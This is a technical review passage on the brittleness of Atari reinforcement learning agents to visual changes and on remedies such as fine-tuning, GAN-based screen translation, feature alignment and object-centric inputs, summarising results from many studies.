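Running both sets of agents on both sets of colors with the same software would show how much of the conflict comes from the colors. Computing the bricks' share for the downloaded agents would test the saliency method. If the share predicts robustness, it should be high in i-DQN and lower in DQN and MDQN.

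### One map, two policies

Two Breakout policies could produce the same saliency map even if one follows the ball whatever its color and the other responds only to a particular gray value, because both depend on the ball's pixels. The map marks a place on the screen but doesn't show whether the network uses the color, shape or position of what is there, and a cosmetic change affects only some of these.

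Changing one property and watching the agent play can distinguish the two policies, but the edit has to be narrow. Atrey and colleagues warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which alter more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player in Amidar also changes its distance from every enemy.

Saliency maps are most useful for deciding which edits to try. A researcher can change only the color of an object with high saliency, make an equally large change to an object with low saliency, and compare the loss in performance. The second edit matters as much as the first, because low saliency doesn't prove that an object is unimportant. In Greydanus and colleagues' Pong game, the researcher would recolor both the paddle, which dominated the map, and the ball, which hardly appeared on it.

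## Can a trained agent be adapted to the new picture?

The usual remedy in deep learning is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the finished network on the new task. Its results on visually altered Atari games are mixed, although it should suit them well because the rules and the best moves are unchanged. On some altered screens, fine-tuning needs much less training than starting again with a new network, but on others it needs more. Another approach keeps the agent as it is and redraws the screen for it, which restored full scores in Breakout.

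### Fine-tuning on the altered Breakout screens

Gamrian and Goldberg trained A3C agents on ordinary Breakout for 60 million frames, then for another 60 million on each of their four altered versions. They compared a randomly initialized network with four ways of reusing the trained one.

| Setting | Layers copied from the trained agent | Layers that keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All | All |
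| New output layers | All except the output layers | All |
| Frozen early layers | All | All except the first three convolutional layers |
| Frozen early layers, the rest new | The first three convolutional layers | All the others |

In image recognition, researchers often freeze a network's early layers and retrain only the rest, because the early layers usually detect edges and other simple shapes that appear in any picture.

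On average over three random seeds, none of the four settings beat the new network. In the best cases they needed as many frames as the new network, and in others they learned more slowly. With the added rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while the reused ones struggled to pass 200 in the same number of frames and varied widely from seed to seed.

Gamrian and Goldberg blame overfitting to the original screen, which explains why a trained agent starts badly on the altered game but not why it then learns more slowly than an untrained network. One possible reason is a lack of exploration. A policy-gradient agent learns only from the actions it tries, and a trained network often gives nearly all the probability to a single action. When the screen changes, it may keep making the same wrong move, whereas a new network tries every action. Gamrian and Goldberg also noticed that their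 agents learned to score with as few actions as possible, which would further reduce the variety of actions they try.

Retraining part of a network can fail even when the picture hasn't changed. In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton trained agents with Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. They copied the first four of an agent's five layers into a new network, froze them, and trained a new output layer on the same game. In Riverraid, the new network never learned to play usefully, even though the original agent had a good output layer for the same features. In the shooting game Berzerk, the copied layers gave no benefit, and in the action game Krull, they led to faster learning and a higher final score.

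Some of the failures Gamrian and Goldberg report may therefore have occurred because reinforcement learning is difficult with a partly trained network, rather than because of the rectangle or the lines. Running the same four settings on the unaltered game would separate the two causes.

### Where fine-tuning helped

Fine-tuning worked much better in Pong. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) made seven variants of the game: a black background, a white background, a fixed pattern of noise, a smaller picture, and three flipped pictures. The flips count as cosmetic under the formal definition, since flipping the screen back recovers the original. A person would still find some of them hard, because in upside-down Pong the paddle goes down when the player pushes up.

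Researchers trained A3C agents on one version of a game and then on another, and compared each with a new network trained only on the second version. They measured the area under the learning curve, or the average score over the whole of training, as a percentage of the new network's. A value of 100% means the earlier training gave no benefit.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| New network | 100% | 100% |
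| Copied network, only the output layer learns | 35% | 7% |
| Copied network, all layers learn | 181% | 160% |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209% | 169% |
| Progressive network, three columns | 222% | 183% |
| Two columns, the first one random and frozen | 134% | 131% |

A progressive network keeps the trained network, freezes it, and adds a second network, or column, beside it. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it in both columns:

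$$n_i = f(W_i\,n_{i-1} + U_i\,o_{i-1})$$

Here n and o are the outputs of the new and the old column, i is the layer number, W holds the weights inside the new column, U holds the weights of the sideways connections, and f sets negative values to zero. Each further old column adds another U term. Training changes only the new column's W and U, so the new column can use, modify or ignore what the old one computes, and the old agent can still play the original game. The drawbacks are that the network grows with every new version of the game and that someone has to specify which column to use for which game.

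The last row of the table is a control in which the frozen column has random weights and so contains nothing learned from Pong. Adding this column still raised the mean to 134%. Part of the progressive networks' advantage therefore comes from having a larger network, and the rest from reusing what the first column learned.

Rusu and colleagues also measured how strongly the final policy depended on each layer of each column. This shows which layers a visual change disrupts. After a left-to-right flip, the network reused both convolutional layers but had to relearn most of the next layer, because the ball and paddle now appeared in different places. After the picture shrank, it reused the first layer and learned a new second one. When noise was added, it relearned part of the first layer. In ordinary Pong, an agent relied on essentially one of the eight filters in its first layer to detect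 both the moving ball and the paddle. If a new color stops that filter from responding, the agent has no other filter to rely on.

These results help explain why training only the output layer failed. If the damage is in the first or second layer, the output layer receives features that no longer describe the game properly, and no choice of output weights can fully compensate.

### Why the results disagree

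When every layer could learn, reusing the network helped a great deal in Pong but not at all in Breakout. The results for the two games agree only when just the output layer was retrained, although Gamrian and Goldberg describe their Breakout results as consistent with the Pong results.

The area under the learning curve makes reuse look better than a comparison of final scores would. An agent that reaches 20 points in Pong after 5 million steps gets a larger area than one that needs 10 million, even if both then stay at 20. Sobol, Wolf and Taigman (2018) criticize the measure for this reason in *Visual Analogies between Atari Games for Studying Transfer Learning in RL*. But Gamrian and Goldberg found no gain in speed either, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict.

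How the runs were selected may matter more. Rusu and colleagues started 25 runs for each comparison, with different seeds and randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate, and averaged the best three. Gamrian and Goldberg averaged three seeds with one group of settings. A learning rate that suits a new network may be wrong for a trained one, and 25 runs with random settings are more likely to include a good value.

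The kind of visual change also matters. In *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018) trained a DQN agent on Pong for 10 million frames. Without further training, it scored −15.9 on a noisy version and −20.9 on one with inverted colors (the worst possible score is −21). Ordinary fine-tuning then worked very well on the noisy version but failed on the inverted one, where it did worse than training a new network. Inverting the colors turns light objects on a dark background into dark objects on a light one, so a filter that responded strongly to the ball may now output zero. Training does not correct weights behind a zero output, which could explain why such a network is slow to recover.

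Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022), covering all 72 built-in modes of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, which players selected with console switches. They trained agents using Rainbow-IQN, another relative of DQN, on each game's basic mode for 200 million steps, then fine-tuned them on each of its other modes for 10 million. In most cases, the fine-tuned agents beat both the unadapted agents and new networks trained for 10 million steps.

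Few of these modes are purely visual, since most make the bombs faster, the paddle narrower or the traffic heavier. Making aliens or bricks invisible changes the picture but also removes information. Timed Breakout comes closest to a cosmetic change. It displays the seconds played instead of the score, and the ball and paddle move as usual, though the aim is now to clear one wall as fast as possible. Unadapted agents sometimes outscored agents trained on the timed mode for 200 million steps, so fine-tuning had little to fix. This agrees with Beylier and colleagues' finding that recoloring the score display did no harm in Breakout.

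### Redrawing the screen in the old style

A cosmetic change can be undone by some function g that recovers the original screen. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a network to approximate g, in four steps:

1. Run an untrained agent in the original game and in the altered one, and save the screens. Gamrian and Goldberg used about 100,000 frames from each altered game. The two collections are unpaired, meaning that no screen in one has a known partner in the other.
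2. Train a generator G₁ that turns altered screens into original-looking ones, and a second generator G₂ that does the reverse. Alongside them, train two discriminators to tell generated screens from real ones, and reward each generator for fooling its discriminator. This contest makes the system a generative adversarial network, or GAN.
3. During the same training, penalize any screen that doesn't survive a round trip through both generators.
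4. Freeze G₁ and let the old agent play the altered game through it.

The round-trip rule in the third step is called cycle consistency. For an altered screen t and an original screen s, it requires

$$G_2(G_1(t)) = t \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_1(G_2(s)) = s$$

Without this rule, G₁ could fool its discriminator by producing the same convincing Breakout screen every time, with the ball always in one place. The second generator could not recover the real position from that screen, so the round trip would fail.

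In the fourth step, the old policy π, with its weights unchanged, selects actions with probabilities π(a | G₁(t)). The agent never receives the altered screen.

Cycle consistency doesn't guarantee the right translation. If G₁ removed the rectangle but also mirrored the playing field, and G₂ reversed both changes, every round trip would succeed. The discriminators could hardly detect the mirroring, because a mirrored Breakout field looks much like a normal one, but the agent would send its paddle to the wrong side. The moving square causes a different problem. It can be in any of three places, and a correctly restored screen has no trace of it, so G₂ has no information about where to put it back. G₁ therefore can't remove the square perfectly and still allow a perfect round trip, and training results in a compromise between the two.

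Gamrian and Goldberg mainly used UNIT, a GAN whose two generators share some layers, but they also tried CycleGAN, whose generators share none. The table gives the old agent's scores with each translator. The last two columns come from a separate comparison in which they checked the translators more often.

| Altered game | UNIT, main test | UNIT, comparison | CycleGAN, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
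| Breakout, constant rectangle | 362 | 399 | 26 |
| Breakout, moving square | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Breakout, green lines | 300 | 314 | 273 |
| Breakout, diagonals | 338 | 338 | 253 |
| Road Fighter, level 2 | 5,350 | 5,750 | 6,000 |
| Road Fighter, level 3 | 5,350 | 5,350 | 3,200 |
| Road Fighter, level 4 | 2,050 | 2,300 | 2,700 |

In Breakout, UNIT restored the agent's score to its original level of about 300 points on all four versions. In Road Fighter, where the agent had scored over 10,000 on level 1, translation recovered about half of that score on levels 2 and 3 and a fifth on level 4. The later levels also have narrower roads and sharper turns, which translating the images can't make easier.

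CycleGAN did slightly better than UNIT on two of the Road Fighter levels and on the moving square, but it nearly failed on the rectangle. Gamrian and Goldberg suggest that shared layers help when the two kinds of screen are very similar, as in Breakout, and hurt performance when they differ more, but the moving square result doesn't fit that explanation.

### Is this really zero-shot transfer?

Gamrian and Goldberg call their method zero-shot because the agent's weights never change, but the system as a whole learns from both the screens and the score of the altered game.

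A GAN's training losses are a poor guide to the quality of its pictures, so Gamrian and Goldberg used the game score to decide when to stop training. At regular intervals, they paused training and had the agent play the altered game through the current translator. They kept the translator that earned the highest score. This method requires access to the altered game's score, not just a collection of its screens.

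These test games also use frames. For Road Fighter, Gamrian and Goldberg count 50 test games, one for every 10,000 training steps of the translator, at roughly 3,000 frames each. Adding the 100,000 saved screens gives 250,000 frames per level. When comparing UNIT with CycleGAN, they ran a game every 1,000 steps, or up to 500 games, which would bring the total to about 1.6 million frames. That is still far below the 12.4 to 31 million frames that a new agent needed to match the translated scores. Their figure of 100,000 frames for Breakout excludes the test games.

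Picking the best of many single games also inflates the result, since some games go well by luck. In the table, UNIT's score rose on four of the seven altered games and never fell when checks were more frequent, which may reflect this. A fairer estimate would average the chosen translator's scores over a new set of games.

 A fairer estimate would take the chosen translator and average its scores over a new set of games.

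However, luck can't explain the main result. The agent never scored more than 3 points on the altered Breakout screens without translation, but reached 300 on all four with it. Fine-tuning in Breakout was therefore slow even though the network already contained everything it needed to play well.

### Lost balls and invented bricks

The GAN translators made many mistakes, even though most of each Breakout screen only needed to be copied. They added, omitted and smudged bricks, and occasionally lost the ball. A GAN has no built-in rule for leaving an object unchanged, so it has to learn to redraw every brick.

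The agent may have coped because the mistakes mostly affected details it didn't need. It doesn't need an accurate image of the wall to keep returning the ball. Its memory layer may also have helped it keep playing when the ball was missing for a frame or two.

The translator's mistakes did more harm in Road Fighter. It drew cars of every color in red, including bonus cars worth 1,000 points each, so the agent steered around them and missed the points. It left out other cars, and the agent drove into them. The translator also redrew a diagonal stretch of road on level 2 as the starting point of level 1. Its training screens came from an untrained agent, which seldom gets far, so it had few examples of what happens later in a race. Breakout's missing bricks may have a similar cause, since an untrained agent rarely breaks much of the wall.

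Small objects are a problem for this method. A Breakout screen missing its ball matches the correct one in almost every pixel, but it is useless to the player. Sobol and colleagues, who translated between different games such as Pong and Breakout, found raw screens too difficult, so they first removed the background, reduced the picture to black and white, and thickened every object so that a ball one or two pixels wide would survive. The translated pictures looked convincing, with balls and paddles in matching positions, but they were little help in learning the second game. Of three ways to use them, only training on translated screens before starting the real game helped with any consistency.

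A translator could also learn from the policy which details matter. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Navigation* (2020), which studies agents that move through realistic indoor scenes, adds a term to the translator's training that depends on the navigation policy. With this term, the translated pictures kept the corners, walls and free space that the policy needed, and the agents did considerably better than without it. In Breakout, a similar term could penalize the translator much more for losing the ball from the picture than for smudging a brick.

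### Learning from translated play

Gamrian and Goldberg used the translated agent's mediocre Road Fighter play as a starting point for training a new agent. The translated agent played five games on each new level, sampling its actions from the probabilities it assigned them so that the games would vary. The researchers discarded any game that scored less than 75% of what the agent scored when it always took its most probable action. From the remaining games, they saved each altered screen with the action taken and the reward that followed.

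A new network then learned to copy those actions and predict those rewards. After 500 rounds of copying, it began ordinary A2C training on the level. It kept practicing on the saved games as well, but stopped once its average score passed 60% of the translated agent's so that it could move on to better strategies. The new network received the altered screens directly, so it didn't need the translator.

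| Level | Score with translation | Score after imitation and training | Frames used | Frames for a new agent to pass 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,350 | 10,230 | 38.6 million | 159 million |
| 3 | 5,350 | 10,300 | 21 million | 54.4 million |
| 4 | 2,050 | 10,460 | 13.4 million | 111 million |

Imitation reduced the training needed by 61% to 88%. The largest reduction came on level 4, where the translated agent played worst, so the demonstrations apparently didn't have to be good to be useful. The learning curves average 84 copies of the game feeding a single network, not 84 independent runs, so they don't show how much the reduction would vary between training runs.

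### Aligning the features instead of the picture

Redrawing the whole screen is more work than necessary, because an agent's later layers (the controller) use only the features they receive from its early layers (the encoder). Several methods adjust those features instead.

Hsu and colleagues trained a new encoder for each altered version of Pong, along with a discriminator that tried to distinguish the encoder's features from the original agent's. Once the discriminator could no longer tell them apart, the original controller could use the new features. This saved at least a million frames of training when they added grid lines, shrank the picture or inverted the colors. *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari* (Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis, 2018) used a related method to transfer between different games, with a new controller each time. An agent that started from Breakout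 features learned Pong about 800,000 samples sooner than a new agent but ended with a slightly lower score.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, tried to make encoders and controllers interchangeable. They describe each frame by its similarity to a fixed list of reference frames, called anchors. If x is the encoder's output for the current frame and a₁ to a_K are its outputs for the anchors, the controller receives

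$$z = [\cos(x, a_1), \ldots, \cos(x, a_K)]$$

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Two encoders may represent a ball on the left in quite different ways, but both should place it closer to an anchor with the ball on the left than to one with the ball on the right. The anchors must show the same moments in both versions of the game. Ricciardi and colleagues obtained such pairs by altering the pixels themselves or by replaying the same actions from the same random seed.

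Researchers trained PPO agents on Pong, Boxing and Breakout with plain, green and red backgrounds, then joined the encoder of one agent to the controller of another. The table shows the results on the green background with a controller trained on the plain one. The last column also gives the standard deviation.

| Game | Ordinary agent trained on green | Joined, ordinary features | Joined, similarity features |
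|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20 | −1 ± 20 |
| Boxing | 95 | −18 | 66 ± 38 |
| Breakout | 262 | 9 | 28 ± 19 |

In Pong, an average near zero with a standard deviation of 20 means that some joined agents won almost every point and others lost almost every point. Ricciardi and colleagues think small errors in the features do more harm in Atari games, which require precision, than in a driving game, where a player can recover from a mistake. The similarity features also made Breakout harder to learn. On the plain background, an undivided agent that used them scored 146, while an ordinary agent scored 298.

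Joining two ordinary agents failed even when both had trained on the plain background. Pong agents assembled this way scored −21. Separately trained networks develop different internal codes, so the failure of the ordinary features is not evidence of brittleness.

The method also requires an encoder already trained on the new background, and the agent that encoder came from can already play there. The method is useful when there are many looks and tasks to combine. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, the number of parts to train then grows with the sum of looks and tasks instead of their product. Ten looks and ten tasks require 20 parts instead of 100 agents.

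*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that avoids the special training. It uses the paired frames to calculate a single conversion, τ(x) = Rx + b, from one ordinary agent's features to another's. In a driving game with a changed grass color, the joined agents scored about 790 to 860, close to the scores of agents trained as a whole. They did much worse than whole agents in a spacecraft-landing game, perhaps because a small error in the features can end in a crash. The researchers did not test the method on Atari games.

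Such a simple conversion may work because visual changes affect the features in a simple way. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and Panov (2026) examined encoders trained on a single visual style, in their own test game and in the Procgen collection of games. New backgrounds, distracting objects and changed characters mostly shifted and stretched the features along directions the encoder already used, and rarely created new directions. If Atari encoders behave the same way, correcting the average and spread of a few features might restore much of the lost skill. This would not help where the visual change makes two different situations produce the same features.

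The remaining difficulty is finding the correction without the altered game's score or paired frames. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021) addresses this problem in tasks outside Atari, where the agent gets only the new images and a record of its own actions. Its method adjusts the encoder until the overall distribution of features matches the one from training. For Atari, JAXtari could at least supply the paired frames, because Delfosse and colleagues separated its rules from its drawing code. A researcher can draw the same moment of play in both styles and measure exactly how the features differ.

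## Do varied training, regularization or object-based inputs prevent the failure?

Fine-tuning and image translation repair an agent after the screen has changed, and both need experience of the new version. A preventive method has to work zero-shot, without that experience. Some researchers constrain the network's weights during training or vary what it trains on. Others replace the picture with a description of the objects in it. This works very well on recolored Atari games, partly because the experimenter finds the objects for the agent.

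### Dropout and weight penalties

Regularization covers any constraint that discourages a network from fitting incidental details of its training data. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, applied two standard kinds to DQN. The first, an ℓ₂ penalty, adds the squares of all the network's weights w to the error that training minimizes:

$$L = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum w^2$$

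The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight stays large only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset the penalty it adds.

The second kind, dropout, sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero during training, so later layers can't depend on any single output. Farebrother and colleagues applied it to the three convolutional layers and the first layer after them. This could help an agent like the Pong player that relied on one of eight filters to detect both the ball and the paddle. Dropout should spread that detection over several filters, but they could all still respond to the same gray value.

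In one experiment, each agent trained on a game's default mode for 50 million frames and then played the other modes built into the cartridge. According to *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which summarizes the results, dropout with p = 0.1 and an ℓ₂ penalty improved zero-shot play on the other modes. The regularized agents sometimes scored lower in the default mode, and dropout generally required more training to reach the same level.

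These results provide little evidence about cosmetic changes, because few of the built-in modes are purely visual. An agent can improve in these modes by playing in a less specialized way, without getting better at finding a recolored ball. Running a regularized DQN on Breakout with a red paddle and ball would be a more direct test.

*Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* also describes a test by Cobbe and colleagues on PPO agents in Procgen, where a program generates the levels. Both methods improved scores on levels not used in training and slightly lowered scores on the training levels. Procgen's levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of changing only the appearance either.

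### Training on more than one look

A shortcut works only while its cue stays the same. If the ball's brightness varies from game to game, a filter tuned to one gray value will miss the ball during training, and those misses can lead the algorithm to correct the weights.

Varied training works only for the properties that vary. Witty and colleagues nearly doubled their agent's scores on edited Amidar boards by starting each training game with 50 random moves, but all of those games had the usual colors. Variety can also make a game harder to learn, as it did for many of the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on games with videos in the background.

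Zelezetsky and colleagues varied the network's features instead of the picture. They had found that new visuals mostly shift and stretch the features along directions the encoder already uses, so during training they added random noise along those directions, with more noise where the features normally vary more. This trains the layers that choose the action on shifted features, without anyone having to guess which colors or backgrounds will appear.

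In a custom platform game, adding noise improved agents' scores on cosmetically changed versions without lowering them on the original. It also did better on four of five Procgen games than RAD, which trains an agent on randomly transformed images.

A Breakout experiment could test both approaches on a change that makes ordinary Atari agents fail. Researchers would train agents on several ball and paddle colors with clearly different gray values and hold one color back for the test.

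### Masks that keep only the objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) changed the network's input in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. OCAtari software supplies a rectangle around each object on the screen, and a second program blanks out everything else. The researchers compared four versions of this mask with ordinary gray frames and with a list of object properties.

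| Input | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Object mask | The picture inside the rectangles and nothing outside them |
| Binary mask | Identical filled rectangles on an empty background |
| Class mask | Filled rectangles, with one shade for each type of object |
| Planes | A separate binary image for each type of object |
| Semantic vector | A list of numbers such as positions and sizes, with no image |

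The planes resemble the inputs of chess programs, which often have a separate board for each type of piece. They also build on *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Lake, 2020), which added simple object representations to DQN-type agents. The journal version of the mask study, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), focuses on the planes and calls them object channels.

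PPO agents trained on the original games for 40 million frames, with three training runs per input, and were then tested without further training. Here the emulator did not randomly repeat actions. Each cell below gives the score on the original game, then the score on the altered one.

| Game and change | Gray frames | Object mask | Binary mask | Planes | Semantic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
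| Boxing, red player and blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Riverraid, new colors | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |
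| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |

Agents with binary masks kept their scores under all six changes. Object masks, which remove the background but keep the objects' gray values, didn't help at all in Freeway, so the harm there must come from the cars' new brightness and not from the scenery. In Boxing and Breakout, object masks prevented part of the loss.

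In Riverraid, removing the background prevented almost all of the loss from recoloring. The same recoloring ruined the performance of every kind of pixel agent in the HackAtari tests, where it was unclear how much of the picture had changed. Agents with object masks were barely affected, so most of the damage probably came from recoloring the water and riverbanks.

Agents given a separate plane for each object type failed once, when Amidar's enemies became pigs. Perhaps OCAtari assigns pigs to a different type, which would put them in a plane that was empty throughout training and leave the usual enemy plane empty. The class mask would only show the pigs in another shade, and agents with class masks lost no points. If so, redrawing an object can still break an object-based agent by changing the object's label.

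### When the mask removes something that matters

Masks didn't lower scores on most of the original games, and they raised scores in Ms. Pac-Man even though they remove the maze walls. Agents given planes scored 7,188 there, compared with 3,174 for agents given gray frames. The semantic vector was much less reliable. Agents given it scored only 49 in Breakout and 1,697 in Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because a list makes it harder to learn how objects are arranged in space.

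Leaving out the background can remove hazards the agent needs to see. In Riverraid, the river banks destroy the player's jet, but the masks delete them because they aren't on OCAtari's list of objects. The agents still scored about 8,000 points on the original game. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents learned the course of the river by playing.

Masks protect agents from a new water color but also leave them unable to respond when the river's course changes. When the river became a straight channel of constant width, with no splits, agents with masks scored between 2,705 and 2,932, about a third of their usual score. Agents with gray frames fell from 7,849 to 6,689.

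### Object-based agents on edited games

In the HackAtari tests, Blüml and colleagues compared several of these inputs with SCoBots, the object-based agents in which Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their properties and chooses its action with a decision tree. The first two changes below are cosmetic, and the others alter positions, movement or layout.

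| Game and change | PPO from pixels | Binary mask | Planes | Semantic vector | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing, fighters' positions swapped | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
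| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 | 1,154 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |

The pixel agents trained for 200 million frames and the mask agents for 40 million, so the drops within a column are more meaningful than the differences between columns.

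Recoloring barely affected the object-based agents, but most failed when the gameplay changed, even where the new version looks easier. Stopping the cars in Freeway makes the road trivial to cross, yet agents with binary masks or semantic vectors never scored. Their inputs show where each car is, but they have apparently learned responses that fit only moving traffic.

SCoBots coped best overall. They lost less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 variations that Blüml and colleagues also gave to people, and they did better than usual with stopped cars and swapped boxers. The decision tree may help because its rules can compare two objects directly, as the Pong tree compared the heights of the paddles. But SCoBots started from much lower scores in several games. They scored only 21 points in Breakout, so they had little skill to lose, and in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze they did worse than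 random play (202 points).

Blüml and colleagues describe the object-based agents as insensitive to visual changes, but Amidar is an exception. With pig enemies, agents using semantic vectors scored 25 and SCoBots scored 18, compared with 301 and 116 when a paint roller replaced the player. These scores are also consistent with the pigs having a label that is unfamiliar to the agents.

In Pong, giving agents a list of objects can even encourage a shortcut. In the mask study, when the opponent's paddle stopped following the ball, agents given semantic vectors fell from 21 points to −21, and those given gray frames fell to −4. Agents given object masks still scored 20, and those given planes scored 12.

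Blüml and colleagues credit the combination of object masks and a convolutional network. The masks single out the objects, and the network processes nearby pixels together, so it may favor the ball as it approaches the paddle. In a list of object positions, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. But gray frames go through the same kind of network, so the masking would have to explain why object masks did so much better than gray frames, even though Pong has little background to remove. With only three training runs per input, chance may account for some of the gap.

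### What the experimenter supplies

An ordinary agent chooses its action from the picture, with probability π(a | f(s)). If the software computes a binary mask m directly from the game's state s, the agent's policy becomes

$$\pi(a \mid m(s))$$

If an agent receives object data directly from the game's state, its input does not depend on the drawing function f. Replacing f with another drawing function f′ therefore cannot change that input, and the agent's score stays the same apart from chance. Testing such an agent on a recolored game checks whether the software works as intended, not whether the agent can recognize a red ball.

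In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) studied relative coordinates using OCAtari to read the objects from the console's memory. They note that they assume a perfect extractor. The nearly constant scores in the mask study are what one would expect if recoloring never affects the binary mask.

Besides providing the objects' positions, the experimenter decides which things count as objects and which differences between them matter. Those choices can be wrong, as they are for the banks in Riverraid and may be for the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. A binary mask discards the ghosts' color, which helps a player decide how to treat them.

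An agent without access to the game's memory would have to find the objects in the picture. Methods that detect motion should tolerate new colors but can miss objects that stand still. A detector trained on the original sprites might fail on new ones, moving the brittleness from the policy to the detector. A fair zero-shot test would involve training the detector and policy on the original screens, freezing them, and running them together on the altered game. JAXtari's replaceable sprites would suit this test.

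PPO can learn a policy that works whatever the colors if it is supplied with objects in a form that doesn't depend on color. The same algorithm trained on gray frames produces agents that fail, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't reliably make the policy independent of how objects look.

### Coordinates measured from the player

An agent given perfect information about the objects can still fail when the picture shifts if their positions are screen coordinates. In Freeway, a car 20 pixels above the chicken has different coordinates in every lane, although the player should respond the same way. Derstroff and colleagues therefore measured every position and velocity relative to one chosen object, the anchor, which in Atari games is usually the player's character.

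Suppose the anchor is at position p_a and another object at p_i. The agent receives the difference between them. Moving the whole picture by b changes both positions but leaves the difference alone:

$$(p_i + b) - (p_a + b) = p_i - p_a$$

The researchers trained PPO agents for 40 million frames on 13 games, with five training runs for each type of input. They compared pixels with absolute and relative object lists. They gave each kind of list to both a simple network with a fixed slot for every object and a transformer, which handles the objects as an unordered set.

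The test shifted the game within the screen's empty border without cutting anything off. For the object-based agents, it added the same shift to every object's coordinates.

| Game | Pixels | Absolute list, simple network | Relative list, simple network | Absolute list, transformer | Relative list, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 578 → 22 | 255 → 91 | 347 → 305 | 105 → 113 | 195 → 182 |
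| Asterix | 2,800 → 256 | 1,226 → 739 | 1,265 → 1,002 | 10,848 → 3,388 | 213,542 → 187,259 |
| Boxing | 92 → 11 | 93 → 18 | 91 → 92 | −11 → −30 | 90 → 88 |
| Breakout | 205 → 9 | 131 → 95 | 193 → 183 | 323 → 98 | 330 → 309 |
| Pong | 17 → −19 | 18 → −9 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −15 | 13 → 14 |
| Space Invaders | 735 → 258 | 367 → 355 | 488 → 478 | 424 → 334 | 513 → 552 |

Derstroff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the agent's usual score and the game's lowest possible score remained after the shift, which is one minus Korkmaz's impact. Over the ten games that allowed this test, the pixel agents lost 88% of this gap. With the simple network, agents lost 44% when given absolute lists and 5% when given relative lists. With the transformer, they lost 50% and about 1%, respectively.

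The relative agents succeeded because moving objects together leaves their relative positions unchanged. The small remaining differences are therefore noise. The losses with lists of absolute positions are more surprising. In Boxing, the simple network received both fighters' exact positions, but its score still fell from 93 points to 18 when those positions moved together.

Relative coordinates didn't always produce better players. The pixel agents had the highest original score in Amidar, and in Pong the transformer did worse with relative positions than with absolute ones. Derstroff and colleagues think agents may need their absolute position in Pong. The choice of anchor also matters. In a custom game of tag, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor but 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object.

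An object list also introduces a new way to fail, because a network can come to depend on the order of the objects. Shuffling the list cut the simple network's performance by 85% to 93%, even with relative coordinates. Its Breakout score fell from 193 to 2. The transformer was unaffected because it is designed so that order doesn't matter.

Derstroff and colleagues also ran ten HackAtari variants, where the relative transformer lost 4% and the pixel agents only 7%. The 7% loss is hard to reconcile with the earlier HackAtari results. Swapping the two boxers had previously made agents with binary masks and semantic vectors fail, but here it changed no agent's average by more than two points, so the edit may not have taken effect.

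There is a similar conflict in Pong. Hiding the opponent left the new pixel agents at 17 points, but Delfosse and colleagues' pixel agents had dropped to the level of random play. Either the new agents learned to follow the ball or the opponent was still visible in their frames. Hiding the opponent did change the absolute lists as intended, since agents using them fell from 18 points to about −20. Both kinds of agent with relative lists kept their usual scores.

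### Vision-language models as players

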